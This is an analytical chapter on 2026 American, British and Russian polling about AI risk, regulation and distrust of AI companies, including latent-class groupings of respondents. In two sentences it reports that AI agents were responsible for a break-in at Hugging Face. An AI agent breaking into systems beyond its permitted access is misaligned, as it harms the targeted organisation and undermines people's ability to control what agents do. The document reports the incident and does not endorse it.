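Voters heard the China argument, and it seems to have done badly. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) that "'Beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to." This is one lobbyist's judgement after a bad night for her party. Democrats had campaigned against data centres and technology billionaires. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia combined two themes in his victory speech, saying that tech titans build bunkers while warning that their own creation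 risks human extinction.

Groups on both sides claimed success. Public First, which Amodei and other safety advocates fund, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and won 41 of 48 races, but many of those were safe seats, and most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Leading the Future's best-known victory came in June, when it helped defeat Alex Bores in a Democratic primary even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him.

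Winning candidates didn't always adopt their backers' views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect. He then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats the group helped most, called for "federal guardrails".

AI's effect on the election results is hard to isolate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. But the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October poll in which less than 1% named them as the most important issue. The two findings are compatible, because voters can name several major factors but only one most important issue. Both questions combine AI with data centres, so neither poll distinguishes voters angry about electricity bills from those who fear extinction.

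After the election, Hunt pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Democrats will have at least 56 seats, so they may need up to four Republican votes. Hunt urged anyone serious about regulation and "frontier lab safety" to build a broad coalition. He did not raise any of the three objections.

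## What surveys show about public views of AI risk

Most Americans worry about AI and want the government to regulate it, which gave opponents of strict rules a practical reason to campaign on other subjects in 2026. In one September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 9% opposed them. Most Americans also distrust the companies, but most have little confidence that the government can regulate AI well.

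Pollsters rarely ask about the three objections directly. They ask how concerned people are, whom they trust and whether AI is developing too fast, and the answers match the objections only loosely. Someone who isn't concerned about extinction may think it is impossible, or may have more pressing worries. Many of the polls also took place in the second half of September, shortly after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for a slowdown, so people may have been more anxious than usual.

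### How many people think AI is harmless

The objection that AI cannot cause serious harm has little public support. In *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 how risky AI would be for society. Only 2.9% answered "not at all risky" and 11.5% "mostly not risky". Nearly half (48.6%) chose "mostly risky" or "very risky", and the other 37.0% chose "somewhat risky". Fewer (24.1%) thought AI would be mostly or very risky for them personally.

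One reason behind the objection is much more popular than the objection itself. In the same survey, 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems, which produce text or images, "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33.3% disagreed. This is roughly Pedro Domingos's view of AI as an obedient tool. But only 21.1% thought generative AI posed little or no risk to society, so about half of the people who see it as obedient, if not more, must still see some danger in it. (They gave these answers nine months before the Hugging Face break-in.)

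In 2025 Gallup asked a question similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's about whether AI is a normal technology. According to BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025), 49% called AI "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" that people will learn to use to improve their lives. Another 49% called it very different from earlier technologies and a threat to humans and society. Neither answer suited people who thought AI was both fairly ordinary and dangerous.

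Respondents to polls in September 2026 were more pessimistic. Reuters/Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September, and 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The question is partly about the companies, but someone who believed AI could not cause serious harm would have little reason to say yes. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm.

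People mostly think of everyday harms. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey conducted in two waves, of 1,330 adults from 17 February to 20 March and 1,320 from 16 June to 19 July. Looking ten years ahead, 69% expected AI to have a negative impact on personal privacy, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. Medical research was the main exception, with 57% expecting a positive impact and 16% a negative one.

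Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears asked specifically about AI for the first time in 2026. Of 1,221 adults questioned in April, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics and 49.7% that it would harm the economy, according to the Greek site Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. Both fears made the top ten, though fear of corrupt officials still ranked first at 61.1%.

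Surveys provide very good evidence that Americans expect AI to do harm, but much less evidence that they expect the kind of disaster SB 53 is meant to prevent, because few pollsters ask about attacks on power grids or an incident that kills 50 people. A parent who worries about chatbots and one who worries about engineered viruses can give the same answer to a question about "serious harm", though they would probably want different laws.

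### Concern about human survival

Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The answers were:

- very concerned, 38%
- somewhat concerned, 35%
- not so concerned, 14%
- not concerned at all, 11%

In total, 73% are concerned and 25% are not. The 25% is about the best available count of Americans who hold the objection about extinction. Being concerned doesn't mean expecting extinction, since a person who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" given what is at stake.

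Politico asked about the size of the risk instead. Its pollster, the London research firm Public First (not the American political group of the same name, which spent money on the midterms), questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% believed AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The other 37% saw a smaller risk or none, or didn't know.

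One adult in six thinks destruction is nearly certain, while the typical AI researcher considers it unlikely. Some of those adults probably chose the strongest answer to show alarm, since presumably few of them are preparing for the end of the world. Even so, the objection is a minority view. Between a quarter and somewhat more than a third of Americans reject the claim or leave the question open, depending on how the pollster asks.

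More people worry about humans using AI to cause harm than about AI causing harm on its own. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing it. Only 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, which wasn't one of the options. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September and found the same order when they asked about each concern separately. Most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Quinnipiac's 33% therefore leaves out people who fear autonomous AI but are more concerned about human misuse.

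This order of fears matters for the debate about regulation because a voter who mainly fears criminals using AI can support testing, incident reports and limits on dangerous models without believing that software will ever have goals of its own. Supporters of those rules gain little by first persuading that voter that extinction is likely, while supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence have more persuading to do.

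Other risks also come to mind before extinction. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin about an earlier Pew survey that let people describe the risks in their own words. The most common answer, from 27% of those who were concerned, was that AI would erode human abilities and social connections. Loss of control came next, a category that included complaints that society would be too slow to regulate AI and that people could no longer tell what was real.

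### Distrust of the companies

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who have none. Another 21% trust them somewhat, and 3% trust them a lot. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) used milder wording and found less distrust. In its February survey of 5,119 adults, 59% had not too much or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) cites a March NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which 26% viewed AI itself positively.

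The 74% are not necessarily believers in regulatory capture. Some people who distrust Sam Altman may suspect that he exaggerates the dangers to keep out competitors. Others may suspect that he hides the dangers to protect sales, which would be a reason to regulate him. Quinnipiac's question doesn't distinguish between these groups, although they would vote differently on almost any AI bill. The second group is probably larger, since most respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought the companies were doing too little about serious harm, and few people in any poll oppose binding standards.

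No American poll from 2026 seems to have asked directly whether AI companies exaggerate the dangers for their own benefit, but three surveys come fairly close.

The first is Pew's question, also described by Yam, about how big a deal people make of AI. Only 21% thought AI was being made a bigger deal than it really is, while 36% thought it was being made a smaller deal and another 36% thought the attention was about right. This is some evidence against the idea that the public sees through a campaign of hype. But Pew asked about AI in general, so the 21% could include people who think its benefits are oversold. Pew also asked the question before the companies began calling for a slowdown.

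In May 2026 the consultancy Slingshot Strategies quoted Elon Musk's claim that AI is a much greater danger than nuclear warheads and asked people whether they trusted him to manage the risks. Its *Focus Poll* (2026) reports that many respondents took the warning seriously, but a majority didn't trust him. Several brought up, unprompted, the contradiction of warning about AI while building it. The result may not generalize well to other executives, because Musk has such a strong reputation, both good and bad.

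The most direct question comes from Russia, where the polling company Russian Field and the science magazine Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online from 3 to 6 November 2026 whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% called the fears definitely justified, 41% probably justified and 31% exaggerated. (The newspaper puts the total for "justified" at more than 60%, but the two figures add up to 59%.) Even in this survey, the pollsters did not ask the 31% whether they thought someone was exaggerating on purpose.

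An American pollster could fill the gap by asking one extra question about whether a specific rule, such as mandatory outside audits, would mainly protect the public, mainly protect large AI companies from competitors, or do both about equally. Until someone does this, any claim about whether the public thinks AI safety is a corporate trick is a guess.

### Support for rules and a slower pace

Americans agree much more about regulating AI than about how dangerous it is. Quinnipiac found that 91% think it is important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who call it very important. "Guardrails" is vague enough that almost anyone can support it. A better question, because it mentions a downside, is whether companies that develop AI should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Support was still 86% to 9%.

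In Annenberg's June and July survey, 68% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said it had done about the right amount and 8% said too much. In its earlier wave, 52% said the federal government should take the lead, 15% said the states should and 33% were unsure. Super PACs that want a single national framework could cite that result, but most of the respondents want more regulation than they have now.

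On the speed of development, each pollster asked something different:

| Poll (2026) | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | Pause AI development to reduce risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or no answer |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
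| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | What should American AI companies do? | 47% slow down, 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated |

The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports the AP-NORC figures. The polls suggest that most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly but that most don't want to stop it. CBS found that very few want to stop AI altogether, and the 30% in Quinnipiac's poll who wanted to stop wanted to do so only until somebody can evaluate the systems. Sanders's proposal for a permanent ban on superintelligence differs from both options, so these figures are poor evidence of how popular it is.

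The public also seems less concerned about competing with China than politicians are. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, and 23% said staying ahead of the rest of the world was.

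CBS's results are more favourable to the China argument. Most people there thought the United States must develop AI faster than China does, and yet they wanted to slow down. The two wishes look contradictory, but they fit together if people believe America has a lead to spare or that China would slow down too. (Annenberg asked what impact AI would have on "U.S. competition with China" and 43% said a negative one. It's hard to know what they meant, since a negative impact could be that America loses or that the rivalry gets nastier.)

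### Confidence in the government

The people who want the government to regulate AI don't expect it to do the job well. In Pew's February survey, 67% had not too much or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The rise hides two large movements in opposite directions, which Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) sets out:

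| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Between the two surveys, the White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican, and the share of Democrats with little confidence rose by 20 points. A settled belief about what agencies can do wouldn't have changed that much in two years. Many people evidently took a question about "the U.S. government" to be about the current president, so the 67% is weak evidence that Americans think regulation can't work. Still, more than half of each party's supporters had little confidence in both surveys.

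AP-NORC found a similar pattern. 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on the issue. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle it better.

Most people don't seem to conclude from their low confidence in government that a bad regulator is worse than none, since they didn't oppose the independent standards in Quinnipiac's poll. The word "independent" may be part of the appeal because it suggests someone who works for neither Anthropic nor Trump, although somebody still has to appoint and pay that person.

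### What has changed since 2021

Only repeated questions can show a trend, and the longest useful series is Pew's. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The latest round, described in Pew Research Center (2026), had 3,488 respondents:

| Date | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
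| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise in concern from 37% to 52%, which is often described as steady, happened in the eight months after December 2022, when ChatGPT was new. Concern has been flat since. The 2021 question was also worded differently, with a short description of "artificial intelligence computer programs", so a comparison that starts in 2022 is more reliable.

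Other repeated surveys are also mixed on whether concern has risen steadily. According to Gallup (2026), the share who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Since 2020, Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, has asked people to choose between AI's "tremendous potential" to improve life and its "significant risks", such as job loss and data abuse. Its *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026) shows that the share choosing the risks rose from about 33% to 49%, while the share choosing the potential fell from about 52% to 43%.

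Opinion about jobs has changed more clearly. Pew found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024.

Newspapers often report changes in poll results that are too small to distinguish from sampling error. For a random sample of n people, the margin of error in percentage points is at most about 98 ÷ √n, or 2.7 points for Annenberg's 1,320. Pollsters also count some people's answers more than others' so that the sample resembles the country, and this weighting makes the results less precise. Annenberg calculates that it multiplied the variance by 1.67, which raises the margin to 2.7 × √1.67, or about 3.5 points. The margin for a change between two such surveys is √2 times that, or nearly 5 points.

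By that standard, Annenberg's rise from 65% to 68% in the share who think the government has done too little isn't a reliable change. The Reuters/Ipsos rise from 36% in August to 39% in September in the share who think AI is having a negative impact on society isn't either, even though 39% was the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. Annenberg did find a reliable rise in opposition to new data centres in people's own areas, from 49% to 61% in four months. Because 1,241 people took part in both waves, Annenberg could check that the same individuals had changed their minds.

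Surveys that repeated a question show little sign so far that the Hugging Face break-in made people more afraid of AI. Quinnipiac asked about harm in daily life before and after the break-in, and its September result was little changed from March. Reuters/Ipsos found in October that the share of Americans who feared losing control of AI was about the same as in August 2025. Pew and Annenberg finished their summer surveys before OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible, so they can't show how people reacted to that news. Quinnipiac's 73% figure comes from a question about survival that has no earlier result for comparison, so it can't show that fear has grown.

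### Differences by party, age and sex

Democrats are more worried than Republicans on most questions in 2026, but the size of the gap depends a lot on what the pollster asks:

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is mostly or very risky for society (Eom and colleagues, October 2025) | 49% | 47% |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (Politico, September 2026) | 17% | 17% |
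| AI poses a significant risk of destroying humanity (Politico) | 26% | 17% |
| AI development should pause (Politico) | 58% | 44% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, June–July 2026) | 80% | 58% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | about 75% | about 50% |
| AI's risks are very serious (Economist/YouGov, September 2026) | 53% | 29% |

(Politico sorted people by how they voted in 2024, not by party. The last row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).)

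Republicans and Democrats differ least about whether AI is dangerous at all and most about how serious the danger is and what to do about it. This might mean AI is becoming a partisan issue, as Trump attacks the warnings and Democrats campaign on them. But the question on which they barely differ is the oldest, and nobody has repeated it, so we can't tell whether the parties have moved apart or always differed on the other questions. CBS found in September that views don't closely follow party affiliation.

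For legislators, the more important finding is probably that 58% of Republicans think the government has done too little, while only 9% think it has done too much. A Republican senator who opposes all new rules therefore disagrees with most of his own voters, though they may not care enough about the subject to vote against him over it.

Republicans are sometimes more worried about AI than Democrats. WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026) reports on a Sacred Heart University poll of voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey, taken after the November elections. More than 75% of Republicans were concerned about misleading political content made with AI, compared with 69% of Democrats. The poll covers only three states and a fairly narrow harm, so it doesn't contradict the national results.

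Younger Americans are more pessimistic about AI than older ones. In Annenberg's summer wave, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI's overall impact on the country to be negative, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Eom and colleagues found that 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 considered AI mostly or very risky for society, and that this share fell with each older group, to 44.1% among those 65 and over. Gallup reports that opinion of AI also worsened most among young adults in 2026.

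Young people are pessimistic about AI even though they use it more than old people do, so inexperience doesn't explain their pessimism. In Annenberg's survey, only 15% of those under 30 hadn't used AI in the past month, compared with 34% of the oldest group. Across all ages, 54% of people who didn't use AI expected it to have a negative impact, but only 29% of the heaviest users did. Concern about jobs may partly explain young people's pessimism, since 69% of the under-30s expected AI to be bad for employment. CBS also found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways.

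Even among the heaviest AI users, 63% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users. Age made little difference, with 74% of the youngest group and 70% of the oldest saying the same.

The gap between men and women is smaller but consistent. Eom and colleagues found that 51.0% of women and 45.1% of men saw AI as mostly or very risky for society. Yam says women are warier than men throughout Pew's surveys, and the gap is much wider among AI experts, among whom 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect.

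### Britain and Russia

British opinion on AI closely resembles American opinion. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,911 adults, with data collected by YouGov. Asked about the next few years of AI, 69% were more concerned than excited and 19% were more excited. 65% said AI was developing too fast and 2% said too slowly, nearly the same as AP-NORC found in America nine months later.

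Stone also asked people which of two statements about regulation they agreed with more. "We need strong laws to force companies to make AI safe and secure" was chosen by 85%, and 10% chose a statement that people should trust companies to innovate responsibly. The choice is a little loaded, because few people like being told to trust companies. But a longer survey series from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute also shows support for AI regulation, rising from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024–25.

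Yet 80% of the British respondents had little or no trust in their government's ability to control AI. Since 85% wanted stronger laws in the same survey, at least 65% must hold both views. The American polls provide weaker evidence of this overlap because their two results come from different samples seven months apart.

The British survey is also one of the few to cover the disasters that safety rules are supposed to prevent. Just over half of respondents were extremely or very concerned that AI could help create biological weapons (52%) or take control of nuclear weapons (53%). Fake photographs and videos worried far more people (77%). Stone found that people considered the weapons scenarios less likely than the loss of privacy or of low-paid jobs.

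The British were already this worried before the break-ins and resignations of 2026 and that summer's most famous AI incident, which is a reason to doubt that the American figures from September were only a reaction to the news. 68% of respondents thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, while 10% thought it would mainly benefit working people and the middle class. That is resentment about the technology's profits rather than a belief that regulation protects them, and in Britain it goes along with a strong demand for laws.

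Russians also worry about AI, but there older people worry more than younger people. In the November survey, 68% of people over 60 considered fears of losing control justified, compared with 49% of those aged 18 to 29. Among the youngest group, 41% called the fears exaggerated, compared with 24% of the oldest. Komsomolskaya Pravda offers no explanation, and the question differs from the American ones, but the result is a reason not to assume that young people everywhere share the pessimism of young Americans.

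## How members of the public combine the objections

Pollsters usually report results one question at a time. The results show how many people doubt that AI could cause extinction and how many distrust AI companies, but not how many do both. To find out which views go together, researchers have asked people for their reasons or looked for patterns in how the same people answered many questions.

### Why some Americans reject the warning about extinction

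In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 American adults whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It also asked for their reasons. About 31% (342 people) disagreed.

One researcher sorted their explanations by theme and a second reviewed the sorting. An explanation could count under several themes, but only those it stated explicitly. For example, "AI is nothing to worry about" didn't count as a denial of extinction, though it seems to imply one.

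| Theme | Share of the 342 explanations |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% |

Slightly under a quarter gave the objection about extinction. At most 14.4% gave one of the usual reasons for thinking AI cannot cause serious harm (human control, lack of ability or lack of a body). The most popular reason, that climate change should come first, belongs to neither group, because a person can hold it and still think AI might kill everyone.

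Some respondents denied that AI would cause extinction but said they worried about its other risks. Another disagreed with the statement but wrote that AI "does need to be controlled, like nuclear weapons". So disagreement with the statement doesn't reliably indicate what someone thinks about regulation.

The written explanations also understate how many people doubt that AI will cause extinction. About 7% of the 1,101 respondents denied in writing that it would. In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, 13% put the probability of extinction from AI at zero and around 30% put it between 0 and 4%. Many people evidently have this doubt but don't give it as their reason, or have it and still agree that the risk deserves priority.

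The shares in the table add up to about 107%, so the average explanation contained just over one theme. Most people probably gave a single reason, which isn't surprising when a survey asks for a brief answer.

The most common pair was "other problems matter more" and "not a threat yet", which appeared together in 7.9% of explanations. This is close to the 7.8% (0.36 × 0.216) expected if the two were unrelated. However, most people gave only one reason, so almost every pair should be rarer than chance predicts. "Will not cause extinction" and "not a threat yet", for example, appeared together in only 1.5% of explanations, compared with the 5.1% expected by chance. The most common pair may therefore reflect a real connection, since a natural reason to put other problems first is that those problems are already here. The evidence is thin, because 7.9% is only 27 people and 1.5% is five.

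Younger and older people tended to disagree for different reasons. Of those below the median age of 30, 43.3% said that other problems matter more, compared with 27.8% of the rest. Older people were more likely to deny that AI would cause extinction (28.4% versus 19.1%), although that difference only just reached statistical significance. Rethink Priorities hadn't planned to look for either difference and recommends checking both in a larger sample.

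Rethink Priorities reported no theme about companies warning of danger in order to profit. Some respondents may have held this view without mentioning it, since the question asked about a risk rather than a regulation and gave them no particular reason to think about companies.

In April 2026, YouGov had an AI program interview 1,184 Americans, starting by asking what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. Corporate responsibility and trust, a theme that includes profit motives, was raised by 32% of participants, while 20% raised long-term existential risk and 19% raised governance. The participants had chosen to talk to an AI interviewer, so they don't represent the country. YouGov also doesn't report how many people raised both corporate trust and existential risk, which could be anywhere from 0% to 20% of participants.

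### What separate totals can prove

Sometimes two totals from the same poll are large enough to show that many people hold both views. If *a*% of a sample gives one answer, *b*% gives another, and the two percentages add up to more than 100, then at least (*a* + *b* − 100)% must give both. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller group.

In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, 86% supported independent safety standards, and 25% weren't concerned that AI could threaten human survival. That gives these limits:

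| Views held by the same person | Smallest possible share | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| Distrusts AI leaders and supports standards | 60% | 74% |
| Is unconcerned about human survival and supports standards | 11% | 25% |
| Is unconcerned about human survival and distrusts AI leaders | 0% | 25% |
| All three | 0% | 25% |

At least 60 of every 74 people who distrust AI leaders (about four in five) support standards, so distrust of the companies doesn't lead most Americans to oppose regulating them.

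At least 11 of the 25 who are unconcerned about human survival also support standards. Since only 9% of the whole sample opposed the standards, no more than 9 of those 25 can oppose them, even if every opponent is unconcerned. Most people who dismiss the threat to human survival therefore either want standards or have no opinion about them. (Rounding and sampling error could change these limits by a few points.)

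The totals don't show how many people combine doubt about extinction with suspicion of the companies, as prominent opponents of regulation often do. If the two views were unrelated, 18.5% of Americans would hold both, but the true share could be anywhere from almost nobody to a quarter of the country. Quinnipiac could narrow this down by counting the people in its data who gave both answers. Even that count would be an imperfect measure, because someone can distrust a chief executive without believing that safety rules would serve his company.

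### How latent class analysis finds groups

Researchers who have each person's answers can look for groups of people who answer alike, usually with latent class analysis. This method assumes that each person belongs to a hidden group and that people in the same group have the same chance of giving each answer.

Suppose half the population is anxious and half is calm. An anxious person has a 90% chance of calling AI dangerous and a 90% chance of wanting regulation, while a calm person has a 20% chance of each. Within each half, knowing one of a person's answers doesn't help predict the other.

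In the whole population, 55% will call AI dangerous and 55% will want regulation. If the two answers were unrelated, about 30% of people would give both, but the actual figure is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 42.5%

The hidden groups explain the extra 12 points. With more groups and questions, the formula for the probability of any set of answers has the same form:

P(answers) = Σ (size of group × probability of each answer in that group, multiplied together)

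The sum runs over all the groups. Researchers know the answers but not the groups, so a computer searches for the group sizes and probabilities that best reproduce the answers. It can then estimate which group a person probably belongs to. In the example, somebody who calls AI dangerous and wants regulation has a 95% chance of being in the anxious half.

The method doesn't tell researchers what to call the groups, and it often leaves them some freedom over how many to use.

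### Four groups of Americans

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, used this method on answers that 5,255 American adults gave Pew in August 2024. They chose nine questions. Six covered worries about bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and loss of jobs. The others asked whether people were excited or concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation had gone far enough. Four groups emerged:

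- "Concerned Pragmatists" (42.8%) were mostly "very concerned" about each of the six problems, and 65% thought regulation hadn't gone far enough.
- "Extreme Alarm" (29.1%) were mostly "extremely concerned", and 67% thought regulation hadn't gone far enough.
- "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5%) were mostly "somewhat concerned". 44% thought regulation hadn't gone far enough, and 35% were unsure.
- "AI Ambivalent" (10.6%) gave widely scattered answers, though about half had little or no concern about most of the problems. They were the most excited about AI and the most evenly divided on regulation.

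The AI Ambivalent are the closest of the four to the objection that AI cannot cause serious harm, but even they don't reject regulation as a group. The two most worried groups differ a lot in alarm and hardly at all in their demand for regulation. Beyond a certain level of worry, more worry doesn't seem to make people want more rules. (Pew's question allowed only one answer in favour of more regulation, so it couldn't distinguish people who wanted audits from people who wanted a ban.)

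Rafe and colleagues consider the groups different in kind, not just more or less worried. This is only partly convincing, because three of the groups, which together make up 89% of the population, differ mainly in whether their members tended to tick "somewhat", "very" or "extremely". Some of that difference may come from how people use the scale, since two equally worried people can tick different answers.

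Age, sex, income, party and similar characteristics also do very little to predict a person's group. They improved the fit of the prediction by only about 2.5% on the measure that Rafe and colleagues used. Men had about twice women's odds of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists, which was one of the larger differences.

### Six groups in Britain

Stone applied latent class analysis to the British survey of December 2025. He used questions about concern, excitement, trust, the pace of AI and who would gain from it, and settled on six groups:

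| Group | Share of adults | More concerned than excited | Want strong laws | Trust the government to control AI | Think the wealthiest will gain most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 83% | 90% | 10% | 63% |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 97% | 96% | 3% | 88% |
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 27% | 69% | 41% | 52% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 81% | 94% | 10% | 86% |
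| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 46% | 74% | 38% | 61% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 62% | 73% | 17% | 49% |

The Market Optimists worry least about AI, but 69% of them want strong laws and only 24% would rather trust companies to innovate responsibly. That 24% is about 4% of British adults. Another 2.6% or so of British adults are Hopeful Regulators who would also rather trust companies.

The Alarmed Populists and Pragmatic Sceptics together make up over a third of the public. They fear AI, strongly believe that the rich will gain from it, and have very little faith in the government. Nearly all of them still want laws regulating AI.

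Stone's focus groups give some idea of how people reconcile these views. In April 2026 he held five online discussions with 48 people in total, most of whom he recruited to match particular groups. "Rory", who works in the health service, complained that the Labour Party's position on AI "was written by the tech industry that they're regulating". He suspected regulatory capture, but his objection was to the industry's influence over the rules. "Chioma", a policy researcher, thought people should demand a more capable government because "the only entity that can make rules is government".

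People who suspect that AI is hyped can also be concerned about it. "Deepak", a senior engineer whom Stone quotes to illustrate the Pragmatic Sceptics, called AI statistical pattern matching and said that "the word 'intelligence' is marketing". A politician who heard only that remark might assume he opposes AI safety rules, but 94% of the Pragmatic Sceptics want strong laws. Focus groups are too small to show how common any of these views are, but they show that some people connect the ideas very differently from Sacks or Andreessen.

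Experience with AI doesn't explain the differences between the groups. More than 80% of Market Optimists, Hopeful Regulators and Pragmatic Sceptics had used an AI tool, but the share who were concerned ranged from 27% to 81%.

### Five groups in California

Stone's organisation had already produced Diffusion's *California AI Compass*, based on a survey of 1,400 adults in April and May 2025. The *Compass* used k-means clustering, which treats each person's answers as a point in space and assigns the person to the group whose centre is nearest. Unlike latent class analysis, this gives each person a definite group instead of a probability of belonging to each one.

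The largest of the five groups was the Cautiously Disengaged, with 30% of adults, followed by the Hopeful Regulators with 23% and the Alarmed Populists with 19%. Market Optimists and Pragmatic Skeptics made up 14% each. California's Market Optimists came closest of any group in the three studies to opposing regulation, but more of them favoured strong laws (48%) than preferred to trust companies (37%). In every other group, at least 69% favoured strong laws.

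Many Californians also suspected that the industry had captured the politicians. One participant called legislators "completely captured by industry" and trusted nothing they said. Diffusion found that people wanted lawmakers to prove their independence, for example by giving up shares in companies affected by AI. As in Britain, people feared that the companies would weaken the rules, not that the rules would crush smaller competitors.

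### How far the groups depend on the questions

Stone deliberately kept the Californian structure for the British results and split only the disengaged group in two. Many of the group names match partly because of that choice, so the matches do not by themselves show that the two sets of results confirm each other.

Groups with the same name can also contain quite different people in Britain and California. In Britain, 72% of Pragmatic Sceptics were from the professional and managerial classes and 82% had used AI. In California, they were the youngest group, 69% had no college degree, and 58% had used a chatbot. Among Hopeful Regulators, 68% of those in California were excited about AI, while those in Britain were almost evenly split between excitement and concern.

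The choice of questions matters even more. In 2020 Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,700 Americans about the risks and benefits of AI. According to Rafe and colleagues, the respondents fell into five groups. A third were negative about AI, 28.5% were ambivalent, 24% were tepid, and the other 14% were in two small groups, the "ambiguous" and the "indifferent". Rafe and colleagues asked mainly about risks, so their groups differ mostly in how worried people are. Americans' views may have changed between 2020 and 2024, but the two sets of groups would probably have differed anyway because the questions were so different.

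Rafe and colleagues tested their result by leaving out one question at a time. The same four groups appeared each time, and no group's share changed by more than 8.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that the groups don't depend on any single question, but adding a question on another subject might still change them.

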